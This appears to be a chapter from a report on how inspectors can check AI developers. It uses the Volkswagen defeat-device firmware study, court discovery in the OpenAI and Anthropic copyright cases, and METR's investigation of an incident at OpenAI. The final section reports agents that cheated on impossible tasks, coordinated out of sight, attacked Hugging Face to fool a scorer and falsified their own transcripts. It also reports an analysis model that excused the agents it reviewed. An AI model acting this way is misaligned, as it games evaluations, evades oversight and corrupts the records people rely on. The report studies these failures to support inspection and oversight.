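3. It looks for two uses that take the same input, read different curves and feed their results into one range check. In Volkswagen's detector, the input is time and the range check is on distance.
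4. It extracts the curves and checks whether a known emissions test fits between them.

CurveDiff does not rely on variable names, so renaming the function would not hide it. The researchers ran it on 963 firmware images, which are complete copies of an engine computer's software. It analysed 924 of them, in less than two minutes each on average, and flagged 406 as containing a potential defeat device. At least 333 of these had one or more active test profiles. In the others, the manufacturer had set the curves so that no journey could match them.

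The program also found the steering-wheel check in four versions that appeared to date from December 2014, when CARB was already investigating. In these versions, turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second ruled out some of the test profiles.

The researchers analysed whatever firmware they could obtain, so the 44 percent that CurveDiff flagged is not an estimate of how many Volkswagen diesels cheated. The other 518 images could also contain defeat devices of a different design. The researchers found one such device in a Fiat 500X by reading its documentation and firmware themselves. The car's software used a timer to clean the nitrogen oxide trap less often from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, when standard tests are usually over. CurveDiff looks for curves, so it could not have found the timer. Fiat Chrysler had publicly denied that its diesels could detect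 a laboratory test, and had not acknowledged a defeat device when the researchers published.

The researchers had advantages that an inspector might lack. They knew that Volkswagen had cheated, and earlier work on one of its cars had shown roughly how. They also had documentation and the firmware that Volkswagen distributed for its cars. An expensive car can contain 100 million lines of code, so searching it without a suspicion to guide the search could take a very long time. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* recommends a seven-step method of testing vehicles instead, partly because outsiders find the code hard to evaluate. But Kirill Levchenko, one of the firmware researchers, said in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* that dynamometer testing was "just not enough anymore". The Volkswagen case supports using both, because road tests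 can reveal suspicious behaviour and code review can then determine whether someone programmed it.

### What code review can show about an AI system

An AI developer also writes ordinary code that a reviewer can read, and some of it directly determines whether the company follows a rule.

| Code | What a reviewer can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Training scripts | Which training methods and data sources the program can use | Which of them a particular run used |
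| Data filters | Which documents the filter should remove | Whether unfiltered copies reached the model |
| Graders, which score a model's answers in training | Which answers earn a reward | What the model learned from the rewards |
| Access rules | Who can use a model, and with what limits | Whether someone copied the model elsewhere |

A company could build something very close to Volkswagen's defeat device in this kind of code. A few lines could detect an evaluator's account and send its questions to a safer model than the one customers use. Reviewers could look for any place where the program treats known evaluators or published test questions differently, much as CurveDiff searched for test curves.

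Reading code is much less useful if the model itself has learned to recognise tests. The program that runs a language model mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the same program can run a well-behaved model or a deceptive one. The difference is in the model's billions of parameters, where there may be no single line or variable to find. Training can produce the behaviour without anyone programming it, so the developer may not know about it. Examining the parameters directly is a separate and less reliable method, as the auditors in Taylor and colleagues' experiment found.

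Code review can still help explain learned behaviour. If a grader gives higher scores for hiding mistakes, an inspector has good reason to suspect that the model learned to hide them, but needs to test the model to find out.

### Matching the code to what ran

A company can show an inspector clean code and run something else. Contag and colleagues had a mild version of this problem: they could not identify both the release date and the car model for 43 of the 406 flagged images. An AI inspector with access to the company's systems can do better. Suppose the inspector wants to know whether a data filter was active during a particular training run:

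1. The inspector chooses the run from the computing cluster's job log, which should identify the code version and settings file.
2. The company supplies that version from its version history, the record of every change to the code, with its author and date.
3. The inspector reads the build record, which lists the source files, outside software and tools that went into the program, then rebuilds the program and compares its hash with the hash of the one that ran.
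4. The inspector checks the settings, because a filter can be present in the code and switched off, like the inactive test profiles in the firmware.
5. The inspector runs the filter on a sample of the original data and compares the output with the data the model actually received.

Each record could be false. Common version-control systems identify each version by a hash that depends on the earlier ones, so changing an old file changes every later identifier. But a company could rewrite the entire history and calculate new identifiers. The inspector therefore needs a copy of the original identifier that the company doesn't control, ideally a hash the company handed over before training. A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because rebuilding unchanged code can produce a different hash if the program contains its build date.

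Code that serves customers is harder to inspect because a company may change it many times a week. Inspectors can ask for a record of every change and compare the versions before and after each one. This comparison could have revealed that Volkswagen's 2014 update used the steering wheel to detect tests. Inspectors should also check the hash of the program on live servers, choosing the servers and times themselves so that the company cannot install the approved version only for the visit.

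## Court-ordered inspection of OpenAI's and Anthropic's training data

Authors and newspapers suing AI companies in American courts have had more power than Volkswagen's regulators, who for years depended on what the company's representatives chose to tell them. The plaintiffs' experts have searched OpenAI's training data, and their lawyers have questioned its representative under oath and obtained messages between its staff.

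The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other newspapers and groups of authors have also sued. They say OpenAI copied their work without permission to train its models. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a rule of American law that allows some copying without the owner's consent. A federal court in Manhattan now handles these suits together. Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides most disputes about evidence. In San Francisco, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic for copyright infringement in August 2024.

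### How discovery works

Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can make the other produce evidence before trial. In a federal court it usually goes like this:

1. **Requests.** Each side sends the other written questions and asks for documents, data or access to computers. The other side normally has 30 days to respond. A company must also stop deleting relevant records once it expects a lawsuit.
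2. **Objections.** The company can object that a request is irrelevant, costs too much for what it would reveal, or covers confidential legal advice. It has to list the documents it withholds as legal advice so that the other side can challenge the claim. If the lawyers can't agree, a judge decides.
3. **Protective orders.** The judge limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it.
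4. **Depositions.** Lawyers question witnesses under oath. They can call particular employees, or give the company a list of topics and have it choose someone to answer on its behalf. The company's lawyer can object, but the witness usually has to answer anyway unless the question asks for legal advice.
5. **Sanctions.** If a company disobeys an order or destroys evidence, the judge can make it pay the other side's costs. If it destroyed electronic records on purpose to keep them from its opponent, the judge can tell the jury to assume they were damaging, or decide the whole case against it.

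A witness who knowingly lies about something important in a deposition commits perjury, which is a crime.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two training datasets called Books1 and Books2, with 67 billion tokens between them, but did not identify the books. Because the datasets were listed there, the plaintiffs' lawyers could ask for both by name.

### Searching OpenAI's training data

The newspapers and OpenAI agreed on rules for the search, and Wang approved them in October 2024. *Stipulation and Order Re* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024) sets out the rules in detail.

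| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Place and time | OpenAI's San Francisco offices or another secure site it chooses, in business hours, with five days' notice |
| Computer | A laptop that can reach the machine holding the data but no unauthorised device |
| Software | Search tools on the laptop; OpenAI must approve any others but cannot unreasonably refuse |
| Recording | No phones, cameras or drives, except to copy notes at the end of the day under supervision |
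| Notes | File names and statistics, such as the number of matches, but no training data and no encryption |
| Printouts | Limited extracts for court papers; OpenAI has seven business days to supply them or object |
| People | Lawyers and experts who have signed a confidentiality agreement, whom the newspapers name five business days ahead, and who sign in and out |
| Monitoring | OpenAI may watch from outside the room, only to prevent copying |

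A California court adopted similar rules for the authors' lawsuits there, including the use of a computer isolated from the internet and all other networks, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

The rules in the Times case protect the data well, but they also let OpenAI see some of what the inspectors are doing. The company learns what extra software they want to run and which passages they want to print. It also chooses which datasets to put on the machine. The newspapers can ask for others, but they first have to find out that these exist. An expert who fails to find an article on the machine has therefore shown only that it is missing from the data OpenAI supplied, although finding it would be good evidence that OpenAI collected it.

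OpenAI provided two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a larger one, for the searches. The newspapers' lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November 2024, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024). On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the search data on one of the machines. They recovered most of it, but without the original folders and file names. The lawyers said they could not use the recovered files to work out where OpenAI had used the newspapers' articles. They estimated that they had lost a week's worth of results, as Karpan (2024) reported in *NYT To OpenAI*, but did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the data deliberately.

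OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested. It said the change affected a drive meant for temporary storage and that there was no reason to think any files had been lost.

The training data survived, so the experts could repeat their searches. But whoever was at fault, the experts had kept important results only on a machine that OpenAI ran. Inspectors should keep a second copy of their results, one that the company cannot alter. If the material is too sensitive to leave the building, they could keep an encrypted copy there in a safe that neither side can open alone.

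### Why did OpenAI delete two datasets?

In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis, or LibGen, a website that gives them away. OpenAI made the datasets Books1 and Books2 from these files, used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted both in mid-2022, as Stein (2026) recounts in *Opinion & Order*. Lawyers for the authors suing OpenAI argue in *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) that the company used the bland names to hide where the books came from, and that its staff called the datasets "LibGen1" and "LibGen2". They add that OpenAI says it has never deleted any other training dataset.

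The authors wanted to know why OpenAI had deleted these two. The answer could greatly increase the damages, because a court can award up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful.

In March 2024, OpenAI's lawyers first told the authors that the company had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". In January 2025, the authors' lawyers questioned Michael Trinh, an OpenAI lawyer whom the company had chosen to testify on its behalf. Trinh said that legal counsel had been involved in the decision to delete them. OpenAI's lawyers then told him not to answer any more questions about it, citing attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice.

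OpenAI later told Wang that it would not stop the authors from asking about non-use, so she ordered a second deposition. In June 2025, OpenAI tried to withdraw its earlier letters and replace them with versions that did not mention non-use. At the deposition in July, Trinh identified people who took part in the decision and said when they made it, but again refused to discuss the reasons, on instructions from OpenAI's lawyers.

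The authors had more success seeking messages between staff. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that on 1 October 2025 Wang rejected most of OpenAI's claims that the requested documents were legal advice. The documents included a discussion among ten people about deleting LibGen. *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits, names the ten people.

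In November Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over its communications with lawyers about the deletion. She held that OpenAI had given up its privilege by disclosing a reason for the deletion and then repeatedly changing its position. She also thought that by denying wilful infringement, OpenAI was in effect claiming good faith, which the authors were entitled to test.

At a hearing in January 2026, Stein said OpenAI's changes of position were "not a good look", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). In February he nevertheless overturned Wang's order, reasoning that the phrase "due to non-use" had not revealed any legal advice, and that a company can deny wilful infringement without claiming it believed its conduct was lawful. But he said OpenAI's lawyers had been wrong to stop Trinh from answering a question about facts that were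 not privileged.

To keep its privilege, OpenAI had to tell Stein that it would not defend itself at trial by saying it had believed its conduct was legal. If its employees testified that they had believed this, the authors could ask what the company's lawyers had told them.

Privilege protects what a client and a lawyer said to each other, but not the underlying facts. An inspector can still ask who deleted a dataset, when they deleted it, which files it contained and which models had used it. A law could also require companies to record the business reason for deleting any training data when they delete it, which would make it much harder to keep the reason secret by asking a lawyer to join the discussion.

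OpenAI eventually recovered versions of Books1 and Books2 and gave them to the authors, who say these versions are incomplete. An outsider who held a list of the original files and their hashes could check that claim quickly. Without such a list, the two sides have to argue about what the datasets originally contained.

### Millions of ChatGPT conversations

The newspapers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT had repeated their articles to users. OpenAI normally deleted some of the relevant logs, including conversations that users had chosen to erase. In May 2025, Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted (*Order*, 2025).

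OpenAI argued in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) that the order to preserve user data threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. Stein let the order stand in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That October, the newspapers and OpenAI agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve data, with some exceptions, under the court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

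By then the dispute had moved on to which logs OpenAI must hand over. Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million logs, and later to give the same logs to the authors. In December she refused to postpone the handover. OpenAI (2025) complained about the refusal in a filing, saying it was still removing identifying details. Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She also ordered it to hand over parts of its president's journal, and put off deciding whether to impose sanctions. The older logs are valuable because testing ChatGPT today can't show what it did before the filter. They also contain private conversations of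 people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit. A safety inspector who asks for usage logs will face the same problem, and should usually begin with a random sample, with names and other identifying details removed by the company.

As of early November 2026, Stein had not decided whether OpenAI's copying was fair use, and both sides were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, in which a judge decides issues without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works. The US government has filed a brief supporting OpenAI's position on fair use.

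### How Anthropic got its books

In the Bartz case, company documents and testimony showed much more clearly where the books had come from. Judge William Alsup described the evidence in a public ruling on 23 June 2025.

| Date | Source | Number of books |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Books3, a collection of pirated books | 196,640 |
| June 2021 | LibGen | At least 5 million copies |
| July 2022 | Pirate Library Mirror | At least 2 million copies |
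| From 2024 | Print books that Anthropic bought and scanned | Millions |

Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3 and the LibGen files himself. Alsup found that Mann knew both collections were pirated, and that Anthropic knew the Pirate Library Mirror was too. Anthropic could have bought books from the start, but the documents showed that it wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

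For legal reasons, Anthropic's staff later became less keen on training with pirated books, but the company kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey's team bought print books in bulk, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Alsup ruled that training Anthropic's models on the writers' books was fair use, and called it "exceedingly transformative". He ruled that scanning books the company had bought was also fair use. But downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library was not, even if Anthropic later used some of them for training. He ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the damages.

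The ruling therefore depended on how Anthropic had acquired each book. An outsider could not have found this out by questioning Claude, Anthropic's model, because a scanned copy and a pirated copy of a novel contain nearly the same words. But the downloads left records in the company's files, and its staff could explain those records.

The evidence about training was less complete. Anthropic gave the writers a spreadsheet showing the mix of data it used for various models, but took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing over it when Alsup ruled. The public record therefore contains much more detail about which books Anthropic downloaded than about which ones each model was trained on.

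In July Alsup allowed the three writers to represent other copyright owners whose books were in the LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror files, which greatly increased the amount Anthropic could lose. In September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each. Damages for that many books would have ranged from about $360 million at the legal minimum of $750 per work to about $72 billion at the maximum of $150,000. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval on 25 September 2025.

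The list covered far fewer than 7 million books because the libraries contained duplicates and the settlement included only works that met conditions such as timely registration with the US Copyright Office. The lawyers had to match file names and book numbers with copyright records. Counting files therefore doesn't give the number of violations.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025) contrasts the two cases. Alsup criticised Anthropic for keeping pirated books permanently, while Wang thought OpenAI's deletion of its pirated books might be evidence of wilful infringement. The blog concludes, "Damned if you do, damned if you don't". That is a little too sympathetic, since both companies could have bought the books, but companies do need a clear way to stop using data without destroying the evidence that they used it. They could delete their working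 copies and leave a sealed copy and a list of the files with an independent custodian.

### Strengths and costs of discovery

The main strength of discovery is that the inspectors want to find something. An auditor paid by the company may hope for another contract, but the newspapers' experts work for the company's opponent, so they have good reason to question a missing folder or an answer that has changed since the last letter. They may also exaggerate, so the company can question them under oath and call its own experts.

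The oath also makes evasion easier to see, because OpenAI could revise its letters but could not remove Trinh's testimony from the record. The duty to preserve evidence carries penalties, so an employee who deletes files during a lawsuit exposes the company to serious risk. But the duty begins only when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so the company may lawfully have deleted the most useful records years earlier. A statute could require AI developers to keep training records from the start.

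Discovery is also slow. Nearly a year after the Times sued, the newspapers' experts were still in their first weeks of searching, and after almost three years there was no ruling on fair use. According to Wang (2025), in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc*, the newspapers noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to review up to 667,000 documents. Bartz and the other writers reached a settlement in about a year, but even that is long enough for a company to replace the model.

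Most of what the experts learn also stays secret. Under the protocol in the Times case, all training data is for "attorneys' eyes only", so even the newspapers' editors cannot normally see it. The European Union requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but an expert who finds during a lawsuit that a summary is false may have no right to tell a regulator. The public learns about confidential evidence mainly when a judge describes it in a ruling, as Alsup did, and a settlement can prevent such a ruling.

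Finally, the legal claim limits what the inspectors can ask. The authors who sued can find out who downloaded a pirated book, but not whether the resulting model helped someone make a weapon.

### California's suit over safety

In a lawsuit about safety, a court could order the inspection of different records. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing of AI agents, some of which had broken into Hugging Face in July. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a community shares.

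Before suing, Bonta tried to get information by subpoena, a formal demand for evidence. His office served one at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the office says that OpenAI replied to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

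OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures count the same kind of incident, the subpoena revealed at least 53 that OpenAI had not disclosed publicly. The state says it still lacks details of the incidents.

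OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with the attorney general, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

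As of November 2026, California had filed its complaint in San Francisco's state court, and the court had not ruled on the claims. If the case goes ahead, California can use discovery much as the authors did. It could ask for logs from the test environments, the alerts that OpenAI's monitors produced and any messages in which staff discussed them. It could also question the people who decided which incidents to disclose. All of this bears directly on whether OpenAI's public statements were misleading. OpenAI will probably object that some of the material is legal advice and some would help hackers.

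The fines alone might not matter much to a company of OpenAI's size. California is seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation of its unfair competition law. The total would be $265,000 if the court counted each of 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation, but it could be far higher if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations and a court order to change how OpenAI operates. Such an order could require regular inspections, giving California access to the company long after the lawsuit ended.

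## The outside investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

More than three months before California sued OpenAI, the company let three outside researchers examine how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and took part under a contract with METR. The researchers had no subpoena or court order, so they could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them.

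In early July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week from the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted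 the FBI.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI and METR reached an agreement on 29 July, and the investigators started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. They agreed to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
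5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones METR had proposed for such investigations a day earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which let the investigators put some of the blame on the test. They did conclude that the impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating.

OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model had first gained administrator access to the software store behind the message board on 26 June, and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and went on compromising its own systems after 13 July, so the period left out a good deal of their activity.

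The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the company's response. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents had done, but could not determine whether OpenAI had been careless or had broken a rule or public promise.

The investigators had incomplete records even for the agreed period. On 6 July, while fixing the security problem, OpenAI replaced the software store and erased the messages on it. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. OpenAI had a good reason to replace the store, but a company that may later face an inspection should copy the old records first.

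METR took no payment. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence, worth about $400,000.

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. It withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

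According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the omissions marked in the text. Other inspectors should include a similar statement. Readers still have to trust the inspector's judgement, but they know that someone who saw the missing passages has said that nothing else important was removed.

### What the investigators saw

The main evidence was about 1,300 agent transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and reasoning. These differ from training transcripts, which an inspector can use to re-run part of a model's training. OpenAI also supplied 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments of files that agents had split up to post, and the investigators reassembled the entries into more than 70,000 messages and files.

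About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and said that even its own researchers could not use it. The investigators therefore could not test whether it would behave the same way in a similar situation. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset.

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, mainly about the agents' behaviour and how the company had assembled the data. One researcher said OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many followed instructions from other agents. Several said the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. An inspector with legal powers would probably have asked for the training records next, but training was outside the scope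 of this investigation.

The investigation corrected the explanation of why the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI first said they did it to steal the test's solutions. The investigators found that most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the main motive for the attack.

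### Testing whether the records were complete

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI added about 200 during the first visit. Its staff had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. Such a search is a sensible way to start, but it can miss agents whose part in the attack nobody has recognised yet.

In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of the broader data they wanted. They offered to continue without it if they could say in their report what data was missing. OpenAI said the data would take substantial time to assemble, and accepted the offer.

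On the second visit, the investigators measured how much was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agents for only three of those. OpenAI later looked more closely and found six. It then checked about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

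OpenAI invited the investigators back a third time and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time a simple search had picked out the agents that used the main message board, whether or not anyone thought them important.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Result of the completeness test |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Not yet tested |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Authors found for 3 of 15 messages about the attack |
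| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Authors found for 99 of 100 messages on any subject |

In the final test, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that posted them. They linked six more to a particular agent without finding the action, and could not trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. The sample supports a figure of about 95 percent. If agents outside the set had written 5 percent of the messages, a random sample of 100 would include at most one of theirs only about 4 percent of the time.

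The test works because every message has an author, so the board gave the investigators a list of agents that should appear in the transcripts. Similarly, the IAEA used South Africa's uranium feed to work out how much enriched uranium should exist. Inspectors could use the same method on other records, by picking payments from a company's accounts and looking for the projects they funded, or by picking repair tickets and looking for the training runs that the failures interrupted.

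But the test could not reveal an agent that helped with the attack without posting on the main board. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95 percent of the messages that agents had exchanged through the software store, but the investigators did not check that estimate carefully. They also found that some agents had communicated through outside services. Because many transcripts had gaps or ended early, the investigators estimated that they had covered only a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

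With the extra data, the investigators learned on their third visit that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to many others. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They also discovered on that visit that agents had falsified some of the transcripts.

The investigators could not force OpenAI to supply any of this. But they could report publicly that most of the relevant transcripts were missing, which would have embarrassed a company that had announced an outside assessment. This probably gave them some leverage. Inspectors invited by a company should therefore insist on the right to describe gaps in the evidence, even if the company can redact almost everything else.

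### Records that the agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contained entries that the agents had falsified. The agents expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The investigators found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people.

All the false entries the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise. But 7 percent is a minimum, because the search that counted the 96 cases missed some they already knew about. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification altogether.

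METR acknowledges that a sufficiently skilled falsification might leave no evidence. It argues that the agents would have had to go far beyond these experiments to achieve that, and that their intermediate attempts would probably have been found. This argument is reasonable for agents that were still learning how to do it, but it would be much weaker for an agent that already knew how.

The agents also tried to change earlier entries in their transcripts and to delete messages from the board. The investigators did not see them succeed. But by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the computers running the software store, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day. The investigators had no transcripts from those last days, which fell outside the agreed dates. They therefore could not check whether any agent had edited the board before OpenAI copied it, which limited how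 far they could trust their evidence.

In the earlier cases, the government or company under inspection had a reason to falsify records. Here OpenAI may have handed over exactly what its systems recorded, but some of those records were false. Hashes would not help, because the records were already wrong when the system wrote them.

Inspectors therefore need a second record that the agents could not reach. Hugging Face had one in its own logs. It counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. The investigators also checked the date Hugging Face gave for cutting off access against the transcripts, and the two agreed. A company could set up a similar check internally by having a separate team log network traffic on machines that no agent can use. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record what AI systems do as security-critical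 infrastructure.

### Relying on AI to read the evidence

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many were several million tokens long. If the average was 3 million, a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 195,000 hours, or nearly a century of full-time work.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. They had it search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, including attacks on Hugging Face, attempts to deceive people and attempts to warn them. Other agents running on the same model followed up the results and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand but did not have time to read much of the analysis from some of the searches.

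GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR gives three reasons for concern.

The first is ordinary error. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The model's analyses also tended to favour the agents it was reading about. In one case an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, citing in part the fact that other agents had approved it.

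The third concern is that the model may have deliberately deceived the investigators. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. This matters most for their reassuring findings. For example, they found that few agents appeared to want to deceive people, but that finding rests largely on searches by a model that might have overlooked or excused such cases.

Inspectors still have reason to use AI despite these limitations. METR says that an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without it. As a precaution, inspectors can have a model from another developer read the same transcripts, then investigate where the two models disagree. They can also plant transcripts containing known violations and count how many the model reports. People should also read a random sample of transcripts in full, because otherwise they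 see mostly passages the model selected.

A company may resist sending its transcripts to a competitor's model. It could instead run an openly released model on its own computers, and the inspector could confirm that nobody has changed the model.

### Was the investigation independent?

Some critics said the investigation was not independent. OpenAI had set the dates, agreed to only seven questions, supplied all the data and kept the right to redact the result. It could also decline to invite METR after the next incident, which gave METR a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

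Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who wrote that the only people known to have examined the incident "did so at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". The two experts want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, employ its own specialists and work with outside groups such as METR.

In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into the break-in. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He was referring to OpenAI's own 37-page report, which came out on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

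METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledged that these concerns affected some of its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. It also described OpenAI as very forthcoming and called the investigation an excellent precedent.

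The report contains much that was unwelcome to OpenAI and describes its own weaknesses in unusual detail, so its account of what the agents did deserves a fair amount of trust. But OpenAI decided which subjects the investigators could examine, and it excluded the ones most likely to reveal mistakes by its own staff.

The day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents. The proposal, as summarised by The Decoder, set out the access METR thought a thorough inquiry would need. METR did not get most of that access at OpenAI.

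| What METR proposed | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None |
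| Retraining without parts of the data, to see what caused the behaviour | None |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site, plus time for writing |

The two rows marked "None" matter most for preventing another incident. If training had rewarded agents for cheating, an inspector could find examples in the training data and ask who had known about them. Retraining would be expensive, but it could test whether those examples had caused the behaviour. METR also saw value in narrower inquiries that establish basic facts quickly, and the investigation at OpenAI is best seen as one of these.

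OpenAI has also given outsiders longer access for a different purpose, to test its system for monitoring its own agents. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks on the testing.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

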